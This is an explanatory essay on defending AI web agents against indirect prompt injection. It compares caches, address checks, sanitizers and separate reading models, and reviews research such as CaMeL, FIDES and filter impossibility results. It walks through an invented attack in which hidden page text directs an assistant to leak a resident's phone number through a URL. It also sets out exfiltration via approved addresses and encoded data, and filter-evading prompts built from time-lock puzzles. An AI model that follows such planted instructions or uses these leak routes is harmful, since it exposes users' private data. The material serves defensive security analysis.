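# Caches, proxies, sanitizers and summarizers between AI agents and the web: security gained and trust moved

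## How an agent reads the web and where an intermediary sits

An AI agent is a program that combines a large language model with tools the model can call, such as a web search, a mailbox or a file store. Many agents use the web for tasks such as comparing prices, reading software documentation or answering questions about a local service. Strangers write the pages and can include text meant for the agent rather than human visitors. Such text may lead the agent to give a false answer or send its user's data to someone else.

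Partly for that reason, many agents no longer read pages directly. They read them through an intermediary, which is any system that fetches, stores, checks, edits or rewrites web content before it reaches the agent's main model. The main model holds the user's task and data and decides which tools to call. The retrieval provider is the organisation that runs the intermediary. An intermediary may keep hostile content away from the agent, but it is also another system that attackers can target and users must trust.

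### From question to context window

Suppose a resident asks an assistant which day the council collects the bins. The assistant can read the resident's email and open web pages. The council's page lists the collection days, but an attacker who broke into the site has added text that browsers do not display. This text contains instructions for AI assistants to find the resident's phone number in the mailbox, then open an address on the attacker's website with the number attached. The example is invented, but Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tested his own system on a fairly similar page.

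The model cannot open the council's page itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". Instead, the model produces a tool call, a structured piece of output that names a tool and its arguments, here the fetch tool and the page's address. Ordinary software picks up the tool call, sends a request to the council's web server, and extracts the text from the page code that the server returns. This is a live fetch, meaning that the website receives a request when the agent wants the page. Sometimes the developer's own application does this work, but Anthropic also offers a web fetching tool that it runs on its own servers.

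The software then calls the model a second time. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, this second request contains the tool definitions, the original prompt, the model's tool call and the tool's output. Together they make up the context window, the text the model reads to produce its next output. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* estimates that an average web page of 10 kilobytes adds about 2,500 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The model then either answers the user or makes another tool call, which repeats the cycle.

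The text extracted for the resident probably still includes the hidden block because, as Saxton explains, a text extractor does not apply the styling that hides it from people. The context window therefore holds the resident's question, the collection days and the attacker's directions. If the model follows those directions, it uses its next tool calls to search the mailbox and open the attacker's address, and the phone number appears in the attacker's server log. The resident may still get the right collection day and notice nothing.

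### Why text on a page can act as an instruction

Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in content that a model reads while working for someone else, to change what the model does. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept. It showed that an attacker needs no access to the chat and can place text where the model is likely to retrieve it, whereas earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing into the chat. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4-based chatbot and found that text invisible to the person viewing a page could affect the model. They argued that for a model with retrieval, processing an untrusted page is comparable to running a stranger's code.

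Older systems have had similar problems. Telephone networks once carried voices and control signals on the same line, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) explains that this ended only when a new standard in the 1980s moved the control signals to a separate channel. Databases have a comparable fix, a form of query in which the database engine can never treat user input as a command.

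Language models have no such second channel. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a model doesn't separate data from instructions and only predicts the next token from all the text so far. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges, and he doubts that anyone will ever fix this flaw as thoroughly as developers fixed SQL injection.

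Developers mark where text comes from by wrapping it in tags that assign a role, such as system, user or tool, and they train models to rank the user's words above a tool's output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that planted commands work because they sound like the user. The researchers trained simple classifiers, or probes, to read the role from a model's internal activations. They used identical passages inside different role tags, so the probes could learn only from the tags. They then gave models text written in a user's style but tagged as tool output. In one model, the probe rated this text 87.6% user and 9.3% tool. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, success rose from 2% where the measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

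In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that a probe could still recover a text's role after its content and format changed, but that finding this signal did not identify what controlled the model's next action. Editing the model's internal state just before the action or at the injected text reduced attacks, while editing it at random positions had little effect. A model may therefore carry information about where a text came from and still act on the text.

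The layout of the conversation also affects which instructions a model follows. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions and changed only how the instructions arrived. When two conflicting instructions shared one message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the same instructions came in separate messages, the models followed the earlier one only 23% to 63% of the time. They flagged the conflict or hedged in at most 2.9% of replies. These were ordinary contradictions rather than attacks, but the result suggests that an intermediary could change a model's behaviour by delivering a page in a different position or wrapper, without altering its text.

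Some researchers want to build the missing separation between instructions and data into the model. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes an architecture that rotates the internal representation of data so that, from the start, it differs from that of instructions. According to the paper, Zverev and colleagues had earlier tested several models and found that none reliably separated the two, and that neither better prompts nor fine-tuning adequately fixed the problem.

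The newest commercial models nevertheless resist more attacks than their predecessors did. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, citing Anthropic's figures, that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection evaluation it includes.

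That leaves an intermediary with less to prevent when the main model is strong, but still with something, because a score on known attacks is weak evidence about new ones. Ye and colleagues found that standard injections succeeded against most of the models in their agent test at most 2% of the time, while text imitating the model's own reasoning succeeded 56% to 70% of the time. Those models are now old, but developers no longer rely on the standard tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used tests, and describes an automated attacker the company trained to find further weaknesses.

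### Content coming in and requests going out

An agent receives page text from the web and sends requests to it. The requests are easy to overlook because the agent appears only to be reading. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that a website receives the full address a visitor requests, and commonly logs it. Whoever runs the site can therefore read anything the model puts in the address, such as an email subject or a phone number. The agent can send the request in the background, for instance when it loads an image. Sending private data to an attacker, in this or any other way, is called exfiltration.

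The developer and writer Simon Willison gave the usual name, the lethal trifecta, to the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of communicating externally (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025). The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and an agent that follows them takes the private data and sends it to the attacker. In the council example, the theft would not start without the hidden block on the page. If the agent had no access to the mailbox, it would find no phone number to steal, unless the resident had typed it into the chat. If the agent could not open the attacker's address, it could not send the number.

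A tool that can open any page supplies two of the three parts, because every fetch sends out a request and can bring in text written by strangers. Connecting such an agent to a mailbox adds the third, access to private data. Vendors have mostly responded to reported attacks by blocking the routes through which data can leave, and Willison, in *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*, considers this generally the easiest of the three parts to remove.

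Blocking an agent from sending data out prevents data theft but not other harm. Greshake and colleagues warned that an injected model could give users false summaries or hide particular sources from them. Injected text can also quietly change the task itself, as Howard (2026) showed with a harmless demonstration in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*. He gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz whose file contained a sixth problem that readers of the page could not see. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the extra problem anyway. No data was stolen and the mathematics was correct, but someone other than the user had added to the assignment.

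Judging an intermediary therefore takes four separate questions:

1. Does hostile text reach a model?
2. If so, does it change what the model does?
3. Can data get out?
4. Who must now be trusted?

A defence can do well on one of these and fail on another. Research papers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent follows the injected instructions. That rate covers only the second question, or the third when the instructions are to hand over data. The question of trust has no such measure. It depends on where the trust boundaries lie, the points where data passes from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one and needs checking.

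### Four kinds of intermediary

**A cache** serves a stored copy of the page without contacting the website. A crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, made the copy earlier, so it may be out of date or incomplete. Some sites also practise cloaking, which means serving different versions of a page to different visitors, and the agent then gets the version the crawler received.

If the crawler visited the council's page before the break-in, the resident's assistant receives a clean copy, perhaps with last year's collection days. If the crawler came afterwards, the hidden block reaches the main model just as it would in a live fetch, and it may remain in the cache after the council has repaired its site. If the model then tries to open the attacker's address with the phone number attached, a strict cache has no copy of that address and returns nothing, so the attacker never receives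 the number. A cache that falls back on a live fetch when it lacks a copy sends the number to the attacker. In both cases, the retrieval provider's systems handle the attempted address, including the phone number, and the resident relies on the provider to have stored the page faithfully.

**An address check** is a rule on outgoing requests that lets the agent open only addresses that meet some condition. It is often enforced in a proxy (a server that passes requests on for the agent). OpenAI, for example, opens an address automatically only if an independent crawler has already seen that exact address in public. Anthropic bars its fetch tool from opening addresses that the model has composed itself, and Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, considers this the part of the tool's policy that best protects against common exfiltration attacks. The check limits which pages the agent can reach but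 does not change their text.

The council's page is public, so it passes the check with the hidden block intact. The model may even follow the directions and search the mailbox. The theft then fails because no crawler has ever encountered an address ending in this resident's phone number. The check would not have helped if the attacker had only wanted the assistant to give the wrong collection day. The resident also has to trust whoever maintains the list of known addresses, and hope that an attacker cannot spell out the number by choosing among addresses already on it.

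**A sanitizer** is a program or model that removes suspected instructions from the incoming text and passes on the rest. If it takes account of the page's styling, it would remove the hidden block on the council's page before the main model saw it. An attacker could respond by writing the same directions in plain view, phrased like an official notice. David C is wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker has endless ways to reword them. An overzealous sanitizer could also remove a legitimate instruction, such as the council telling residents to put their bins out by seven in the morning. A sanitizer doesn't control outgoing requests, so it does nothing more to stop an attack it has missed. The resident now depends on the sanitizer's operator to decide which parts of a council notice count as an attack.

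**A reading model** is a second model that reads the page and passes an answer or summary to the main model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses one. A reading model can alter content more freely than any other intermediary because it writes every word the main model receives.

Here the hidden block does reach a model, but that model has no access to the resident's mailbox, so it has no phone number to steal. In a careful design it also has no tools, so it couldn't send one. It can still write the attacker's directions into its summary, perhaps as a note that residents should confirm their details at a certain address, and the main model may then act on the note. A system that accepts only the name of a weekday from the reading model blocks such a note, though the weekday could still be false. Greshake and colleagues anticipated this weakness when they described language models as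 an easily manipulated layer between users and information.

Products often combine several of these parts. Anthropic's fetch tool extracts a page's text, restricts which addresses the model can open, and keeps copies of pages that may be out of date, though later versions have an option to bypass this cache. It can also let the model write code that filters a page before the text enters the context window. Anthropic presents the filter as a way to save tokens, but it sits where a sanitizer would. A resident whose assistant and fetch tool come from the same company has no additional organisation to trust, but that company controls both what the model reads and how it behaves. If a separate firm supplies the pages, the resident depends on that firm for the right collection day, quite possibly without knowing that it exists.

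## What theory says about a filter or cache in the path

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, although some of them might write programs to attack it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed protecting such a machine with a reference monitor. This mechanism checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required that the system always invoke the mechanism, that nobody be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely, so that people could know it worked in every case.

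If a system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements. Anderson's example was a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. The operating system mostly ran with that check switched off, so it counted as part of the security mechanism. The operating system and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

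Of the four kinds of intermediary, an address check comes closest to a reference monitor, because it compares an address with a list and doesn't have to interpret the page. But a reference monitor must always be invoked, so the check has to cover every route out of the agent, including redirects from an approved page, images that the chat window loads and any code the agent can run with network access. The list is also easier to tamper with than the rule that compares addresses with it. If a crawler compiles the list from the public web, anyone who publishes a page may be able to add an address.

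A strict cache controls outgoing requests in much the same way, but it does not control incoming text that way. An attacker who changes a page before the crawler fetches it changes the cache's contents without breaking into the cache.

Sanitizers do worse, mainly because they are harder to verify. Engineers can test fairly thoroughly whether a short program strips invisible text. But there is no list of the meanings a page may have, so a sanitizer that looks for hostile instructions has nothing definite to check against. If the sanitizer is a language model, it is far too large to verify, and its input includes the attacker's page.

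A reading model has the same faults, but its operator can pass its output through a small ordinary program that accepts only a fixed set of answers. That program could meet Anderson's requirements even though the model cannot. A separate section covers restricted outputs of this kind and the related designs known as information-flow control.

Anderson also doubted the value of "tiger teams", groups who tried to break into a system to test it. A successful attack revealed a flaw, but a failed one did not show that the system was secure. A low attack success rate likewise does not show that a sanitizer is secure. A small mechanism does not remove the need for trust either. Anderson warned that a manufacturer maintaining the software could insert a "trap door", a hidden way around the controls, and wanted staff with security clearances to write the security functions in a secure environment.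 Users of a retrieval provider can rarely inspect its software, let alone vet its staff.

### The end-to-end argument

A second line of theory concerns where in a system a check belongs. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, argued that some functions can work completely and correctly only with the knowledge and help of the applications at the two ends of a connection. The network between them can provide a partial version of such a function, which may improve performance, but the applications must still do the job themselves.

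Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The network might lose or change data, but so might either computer's disk, memory or software, so a perfectly reliable network would remove only one of these threats. The receiving program therefore has to read the finished copy back from its disk and calculate a checksum (a short number derived from the file's contents) to compare with the original's. Once the applications do this, a more reliable network only reduces how often they must retry.

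Saltzer and colleagues also describe a case at MIT in which programmers believed that the network protected their files. The network checked data on each hop between gateways, the computers that linked its parts, but not while the data sat inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Programmers repeatedly sent an operating system's source code through it, and the owners of the corrupted files had to correct them by hand from old printouts.

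Whether a sentence on a web page is an attack also depends on knowledge at the ends. "Confirm your details at this address" may be legitimate when a resident is registering for a parking permit and hostile when the resident asked about bin collections. A shared cache or sanitizer usually doesn't have the resident's question. The application running the agent has it, along with the tool call the model is about to make, so by this argument the application should check that call even when the incoming page is supposed to be clean.

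The analogy is limited because agents have no equivalent of the checksum. The application can ask the user before it sends an email, but no simple calculation shows whether a page has steered the model's answer. The endpoint's check is therefore imperfect too, which strengthens the case for reducing the number of attacks that reach it.

Saltzer and colleagues accept that kind of help from the middle of the network. If a network loses one message in 100, the chance that a long file arrives intact falls exponentially with its length, so some repair along the way is worthwhile. The same reasoning applies to an agent that reads many pages. If one page in 10,000 would hijack it, its chance of being hijacked at least once over 1,000 pages is about 9.5%. A filter that removes nine in ten of the dangerous pages lowers this to about 1%. These figures hold only if dangerous pages turn up at random,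 but an attacker who finds wording that the filter misses can put it on every page.

The end-to-end argument also applies less strongly to checks on outgoing requests. Saltzer and colleagues note that a network which automatically encrypts all traffic can stop a misbehaving program from leaking information, which is a different purpose from that of the encryption applications do themselves. An address check can similarly block a request without any information about why the model made it. Saltzer and colleagues call the end-to-end argument a guideline and "not an absolute rule".

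### The interpretation gap

A filter in the middle also has to predict what the endpoint will do with the data. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, studied this problem in network intrusion detection systems, which check copies of the packets travelling to other computers for signs of attack. The monitor and the destination can treat the same packet differently. For example, most operating systems of the time rejected a packet with an incorrect checksum, but some older ones might accept it. Even with a record of every machine's operating system, a monitor could not detect whether a machine had run out of memory and was discarding packets.

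An attacker can use the discrepancy in either direction. In an insertion attack, the monitor accepts packets that the destination rejects. If the monitor is searching for a particular string, the attacker can hide the string by mixing in extra characters that only the monitor accepts. In an evasion attack, the monitor misses packets that the destination processes. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular commercial products, and all four were vulnerable to each of their attacks. Fourteen years later, Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2012) wrote in *Evasion Techniques* that evasion was still a challenge for systems that match known attack patterns.

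Web intermediaries have an advantage over these monitors because they sit in the path and decide what the agent receives. If a provider extracts the text, scans that exact text and passes on nothing else, the filter and the main model at least start from the same characters. They again process different text if the filter scans the original page while the model gets the extracted text, or if the filter stops at a length limit and the model reads past it.

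When the filter and the endpoint are both language models, they can interpret the same text differently, because what a model does with a passage depends on its training and on everything else in its context window. Laddha and colleagues found that merely moving an instruction to a separate message changed which instruction models followed. A filter given only the page lacks the user's question, the earlier conversation and the list of tools, much as Ptacek and Newsham's monitor lacked information about the state of the destination's memory.

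The older insertion and evasion attacks both have counterparts here. An attacker can insert text that reassures the filter but makes no difference to the main model, or evade the filter with text in a language or code that only the main model can understand. A developer could narrow the gap between the two models by using a second copy of the main model as the filter and giving it the same context, but then an instruction that misleads one copy may well mislead the other.

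Ptacek and Newsham also distinguish systems by how they fail. A fail-open system stops protecting the network but lets traffic through, while a fail-closed system blocks traffic. An intermediary that passes on a page unscanned when its scanner times out is fail-open, so an attacker might get a page through by making it slow to scan.

### Impossibility results for filters

Mathematical results put firmer limits on what a filter can guarantee. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives two arguments that a filter judging text by its meaning cannot be perfect. One uses Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have the property and others lack it. A filter that had to recognise every harmful program from its description would need such an algorithm.

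Rice's theorem assumes machines with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not technically apply to real ones. They cite malware detection as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice. The theorem also does not rule out a cautious filter, such as one that rejects everything resembling a program, but such a filter would also block many harmless pages.

Their other argument concerns model outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation described to it, such as a cipher, and that the recipient may know how to undo it. It also assumes that a forbidden text remains forbidden when encoded. For any text the filter permits, some reversible transformation turns a forbidden text into it, so the permitted text could be an encoded forbidden one. A filter without information about which transformation the recipient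 can undo must therefore forbid everything or permit everything.

Glukhov and colleagues say that this second result does not cover inputs, so it does not directly limit a sanitizer that reads incoming pages. It matters more for outgoing data. Suppose a filter looks for the council resident's phone number in the addresses an agent requests. Injected instructions could have the model encode the number first, and the encoded number might look like an ordinary page identifier. The attacker chose the code and can reverse it.

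Glukhov and colleagues point out that a filter can still restrict outputs to a set approved in advance, though this makes the model less useful. An address check does roughly the same for web requests. They also describe how someone can assemble a forbidden output from permitted pieces, for instance by requesting harmless-looking components of a malicious program in separate conversations. An agent can similarly leak a secret in pieces through approved addresses, though more slowly. An attacker who controls 1,000 addresses on the list and sees which one the agent opens learns three decimal digits per request, so a ten-digit phone number takes four requests. Limiting requests and keeping attacker-controlled addresses off the list would both reduce this leak. Glukhov and colleagues recommend ordinary security measures like these, including access controls and monitoring, over better classifiers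 alone.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider an input filter that runs faster than the model it guards, cannot inspect the model's internal workings when in use, and must let innocent prompts through. Their main theorem states that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts that such a filter cannot tell from the innocent ones.

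The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computing to solve. The puzzle's creator multiplies two secret primes to get n and picks a number r. The solver must find r^(2^t) mod n, which means starting with r and squaring t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to do these squarings one after another, so extra processors do not help.

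The creator can take a shortcut by reducing the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, let n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. The solver starts with 2, squares ten times modulo 77 and gets 16. The creator finds that 2^10 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 6 × 10 = 60, and gets the same answer from 2^4 = 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a much larger t.

In Ball and colleagues' attack, the attacker encrypts a harmful instruction with a key derived from the puzzle's answer. The puzzle and the encrypted instruction together look like random bits. Language models use random bits to choose among possible next words, so the attacker can generate an innocent-looking prompt by using the puzzle and encrypted instruction as those bits. The target model recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter that lacks the time to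 solve the puzzle can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

No normal assistant would treat a council notice this way, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography that seemed artificial have often foreshadowed real attacks. For web agents, the theorem means that no fast filter can come with a guarantee for every possible model behind it. It does not provide an attack on any existing product, and finding out how often practical filters fail requires experiments.

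The paper further shows that even a filter slower than the model fails if the model and the attacker share a secret key, or if the model has a public key that the attacker can use. This holds for any filter whose running time is polynomial (growing no faster than some fixed power of the input's size), but it requires a model that cooperates with attackers, perhaps because someone planted a back door in it. The paper also shows that filters on a model's outputs can fail in the same way when the harm appears only after the output takes effect in the world.

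Another extension deals with filters that rewrite prompts, which is closer to what sanitizers and reading models do. The hidden instruction survives such a filter if it is embedded like a robust watermark, a statistical mark that remains detectable after the text is edited. The result holds only for the kinds of edit the watermark can withstand. A sanitizer that changes a few words might leave the mark intact, but a reading model that replaces the whole council page with the word "Tuesday" would destroy it.

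Ball and colleagues conclude that intelligence cannot be separated from judgment. They ask who would make sure that a filter as capable as the model was safe, and why anyone with such a filter would use the untrusted model at all. That reasoning has less force against a reading model, which can be as capable as the main model and still be useful because the developer has given it no access to the mailbox. None of these theorems rules out this separation of privileges, or defences that use the main model's internals, such as the probes that Ye and colleagues tested.

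### Whether the complexity results of 2026 change this

In autumn 2026, AI systems settled several major questions about the difficulty of computation. The arguments by Glukhov and colleagues do not depend on any unproved claim about difficulty, so these results do not affect them. Ball and colleagues do rely on such claims, and the result that most obviously might undermine their arguments is the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in October.

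3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain type of logical formula. The hypothesis stated that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time on formulas with n variables, for some constant c above zero. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))) time. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, but the running time is still far from polynomial. Anthropic's version beats brute force only above 10^10000 variables, according to Voss's *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (2026).

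The extensions with shared and public keys assume that one-way functions or public-key encryption exist. A one-way function is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Neither one-way functions nor public-key encryption could exist if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve. The exponential time hypothesis was a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, as Chen, Rothblum and colleagues explain in *On Exponential-Time Hypotheses, Derandomization, and Circuit Lower Bounds*, so P ≠ NP may still hold even though the hypothesis failed. *Cryptography from Lossy Reductions* had set out further conditions under which the hypothesis would imply that one-way functions exist. That proof is no longer available, but one-way functions may still exist.

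The main theorem needs time-lock puzzles instead. Guan and Montgomery, in *On Sequential Functions and Fine-Grained Cryptography*, prove a separation between one-way functions and the sequential functions behind such puzzles, so the two assumptions need separate scrutiny. Anyone who can factor n can solve the puzzle described above quickly, but the refutation gives an attacker no faster way to factor n, because known factoring methods already run faster, for large numbers, than the new bound for 3-SAT. A large quantum computer would be a greater threat. Ball and colleagues mention newer puzzles based on lattice problems, which might withstand one.

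OpenAI's release earlier in October included a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions, and a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. Neither proof weakens the assumptions used here. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, judged that nothing in that release brought P versus NP closer to a solution.

### The arithmetic of a shared snapshot

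The results about filters don't cover a plain cache, which stores pages without checking whether they are hostile. A cache changes which agents see a hostile page and when. Suppose an attacker controls a page for one hour in 24, and 1,000 agents read it at times spread evenly over the day. With live fetches, about 1,000/24 ≈ 42 agents receive the hostile version. If a crawler instead stores one copy a day at a random time and all 1,000 agents read that copy, there is a 1 in 24 chance that all of them receive the hostile version, and otherwise none does, so the expected number is still about 42.

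More frequent snapshots fall between these two cases:

| Retrieval method | Chance that any agent gets the hostile version | Agents affected if so | Expected number |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Live fetch | practically certain | about 42 | about 42 |
| Snapshot every hour | practically certain | about 42 | about 42 |
| Snapshot every six hours | 1 in 6 | 250 | about 42 |
| Snapshot every day | 1 in 24 | 1,000 | about 42 |

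If each agent independently picks a random time for its live fetch, the standard deviation is about 6 agents, compared with about 200 for the daily snapshot. A provider using the snapshot would see nothing wrong on most days and then a failure affecting every customer who asked for the page. The failure can also outlast the attack by up to a day.

The averages match only because the crawl happens at a random time. An attacker who can predict the crawler's visit can reach all 1,000 agents by controlling the page only at that moment. One who recognises the crawler can use cloaking to show it the hostile text while human visitors, including the site's owner, see nothing unusual. In these cases caching raises the expected number of agents reached from about 42 to 1,000. Caching makes no difference if the page is hostile all day, because every agent gets the hostile version either way.

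Scanning the snapshot before serving it lowers the expected number of exposed agents. If the scanner detects a hostile copy with probability d, and the provider then serves an earlier clean copy or nothing, the expected number becomes 1,000 × (1 − d)/24. A scanner that catches 90% of hostile copies reduces it to about 4. The chance of exposing all 1,000 agents falls from 1 in 24 to 1 in 240, but a miss still exposes them all, and a false alarm denies them all the page.

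The same scanner would reduce the average just as much if it ran on every live fetch. With a cache, however, one scan serves 1,000 agents, so the provider could use 1,000 times as much computation on that scan for the same total. This weakens the assumption behind Ball and colleagues' main theorem, that the filter runs faster than the model it guards, but a slower filter still has to interpret the page as each agent's model would.

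Delay helps only if the provider learns something in the meantime, because a hostile copy is still hostile six hours later. If there is a 50% chance that someone reports the break-in before the copy is released, and the provider acts on every report, the expected number halves to about 21. Adding the 90% scanner reduces it to about 2, assuming the two fail independently.

A provider could also crawl the page twice and release the new copy only if both versions match. Suppose the attack lasts L hours, the crawls are D hours apart and the provider serves an older, clean copy when the versions differ. Both crawls capture the hostile text with probability (L − D)/24 if L is greater than D, and with probability zero otherwise. For a one-hour attack, crawls 30 minutes apart halve the expected number to about 21, and crawls two hours apart reduce it to zero. But agents get older pages, and pages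 that change on every visit never pass the comparison. If the attacker owns the site and leaves the text in place, the two copies match and the provider releases the hostile text.

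## Letting a separate model read the page: guarantees and tests

A reading model protects the main model only if hostile text cannot pass through its answers and take effect. Several designs use ordinary software to control what passes between the two models and which tool calls run. Their developers assume that a hostile page will sometimes take over the reading model, and they limit what can happen when it does.

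### The dual-model pattern

Willison (2023) proposed the basic arrangement in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The main model, which Willison calls privileged, takes the user's request, plans the work and calls tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is an ordinary program, sits between them, carries out the tool calls and stores the results in named variables. The main model sees the names of these variables but not their contents.

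Suppose the resident asks the assistant to find out the bin collection day and email it to a neighbour:

1. The main model requests the council's page. The controller fetches it and stores the text as PAGE.
2. The main model asks for the collection day given in PAGE. The controller passes the question and the text to the reading model, and stores the answer as DAY.
3. The main model calls the email tool with the neighbour's address and DAY as the message. The controller fills in the contents of DAY and sends the email.

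Any hidden instructions on the page reach only the reading model, which cannot search the mailbox but can put any text into DAY. The neighbour might receive the wrong day, or a message with a link to the attacker's site. Willison warned that attackers could use such text to persuade people to hand over their own data. He called his own solution "pretty bad" and also feared that developers adding features would accidentally let untrusted text reach the privileged model.

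### CaMeL and the origin of each value

The pattern can also fail when the plan relies on a detail from the page. Suppose the resident wants to report a missed collection and asks the assistant to send their phone number to the email address on the council's page. The main model's plan is sound, but the reading model has to extract the address, and a hostile page can make it return the attacker's address instead. The controller then sends the phone number to the attacker.

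In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw and presented CaMeL, a system they built to fix it. Willison (2025) accepted the criticism and explained the fix in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The main model writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request. An interpreter then runs the program, including its calls to the tools and the reading model.

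The interpreter also tags every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the system, the tags record where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny".

In the missed-collection example, the address comes from the page, so its tag marks it as untrusted. A policy that requires a trusted recipient stops the email, or the system asks the resident to approve it, even when the page is legitimate. If asked, the resident has to judge whether an unfamiliar address belongs to the council, and someone has to write and maintain the policies. Willison quotes Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledging both burdens.

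CaMeL can also reduce how much users have to trust a model vendor. The planning model sees only the request, so a user could run a smaller reading model on their own computer and keep their emails and files from the company that hosts the planner.

### FIDES and its two labels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a related system from Microsoft called FIDES. Information-flow control means labelling data, carrying the labels through every computation and checking them before an action. FIDES uses two labels:

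- **Integrity** is either trusted or untrusted. Anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted.
- **Confidentiality** lists who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both.

The main model in FIDES plans one step at a time, whereas CaMeL's main model writes a complete program in advance. FIDES also labels the conversation that the main model reads. When a tool returns data that is less trustworthy than the conversation, FIDES puts it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can have a reading model process the variable, or open it and read the contents itself. Opening an untrusted variable makes the conversation untrusted from then on.

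FIDES checks these labels before each tool call. The integrity rule blocks a consequential call, such as a payment, if untrusted data influenced the decision to make it. Developers can also apply this rule to particular arguments, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message body. The confidentiality rule blocks a call that would send data to anyone not permitted to read it. Either rule could stop the resident's phone number from reaching the attacker, because the address came from an untrusted page and the attacker isn't permitted to read the number.

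### How much an answer can carry

Some requests require the main model to learn something from the page. If the resident says, "Move my calendar reminder if the collection day has changed," the model has to find out whether it has changed. Willison made an exception for such cases that lets the reading model choose from a fixed set of categories, provided the controller checks the choice before passing it on.

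When the model that reads the page must choose from a set of n possible answers, each answer can carry at most log₂ n bits from a hostile page to the main model.

| Question | Permitted answers | Capacity |
|---|---|---:|
| Has the day changed? | yes or no | 1 bit |
| Which day is it now? | seven weekdays or "not stated" | 3 bits |
| What does the notice say? | any 100 characters from a set of 32 | 500 bits |

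With the yes-or-no question, a hostile page can make the assistant move the reminder unnecessarily or leave it alone, but it can't introduce a new task. With the eight options, it can also choose the day. The free-text answer can contain a new instruction, such as telling residents to confirm their details at the attacker's address.

Costa and colleagues build this ranking into the labels, so that a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted text. In a similar example, the user asks an agent to check three emails for a meeting invitation and add the meeting to a calendar. The reading model first stores a one-bit answer, whether there is an invitation, in a variable that the main model then reads. If the answer is yes, the reading model extracts the details into a second variable, which the main model passes to the calendar tool without reading it.

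Capacity adds up over repeated questions, so ten yes-or-no answers carry 10 bits, enough to distinguish 1,024 cases. Even a small capacity can have large consequences. Restricting an answer's form does not make it true, and one false yes to "Is this invoice genuine?" could release a large payment.

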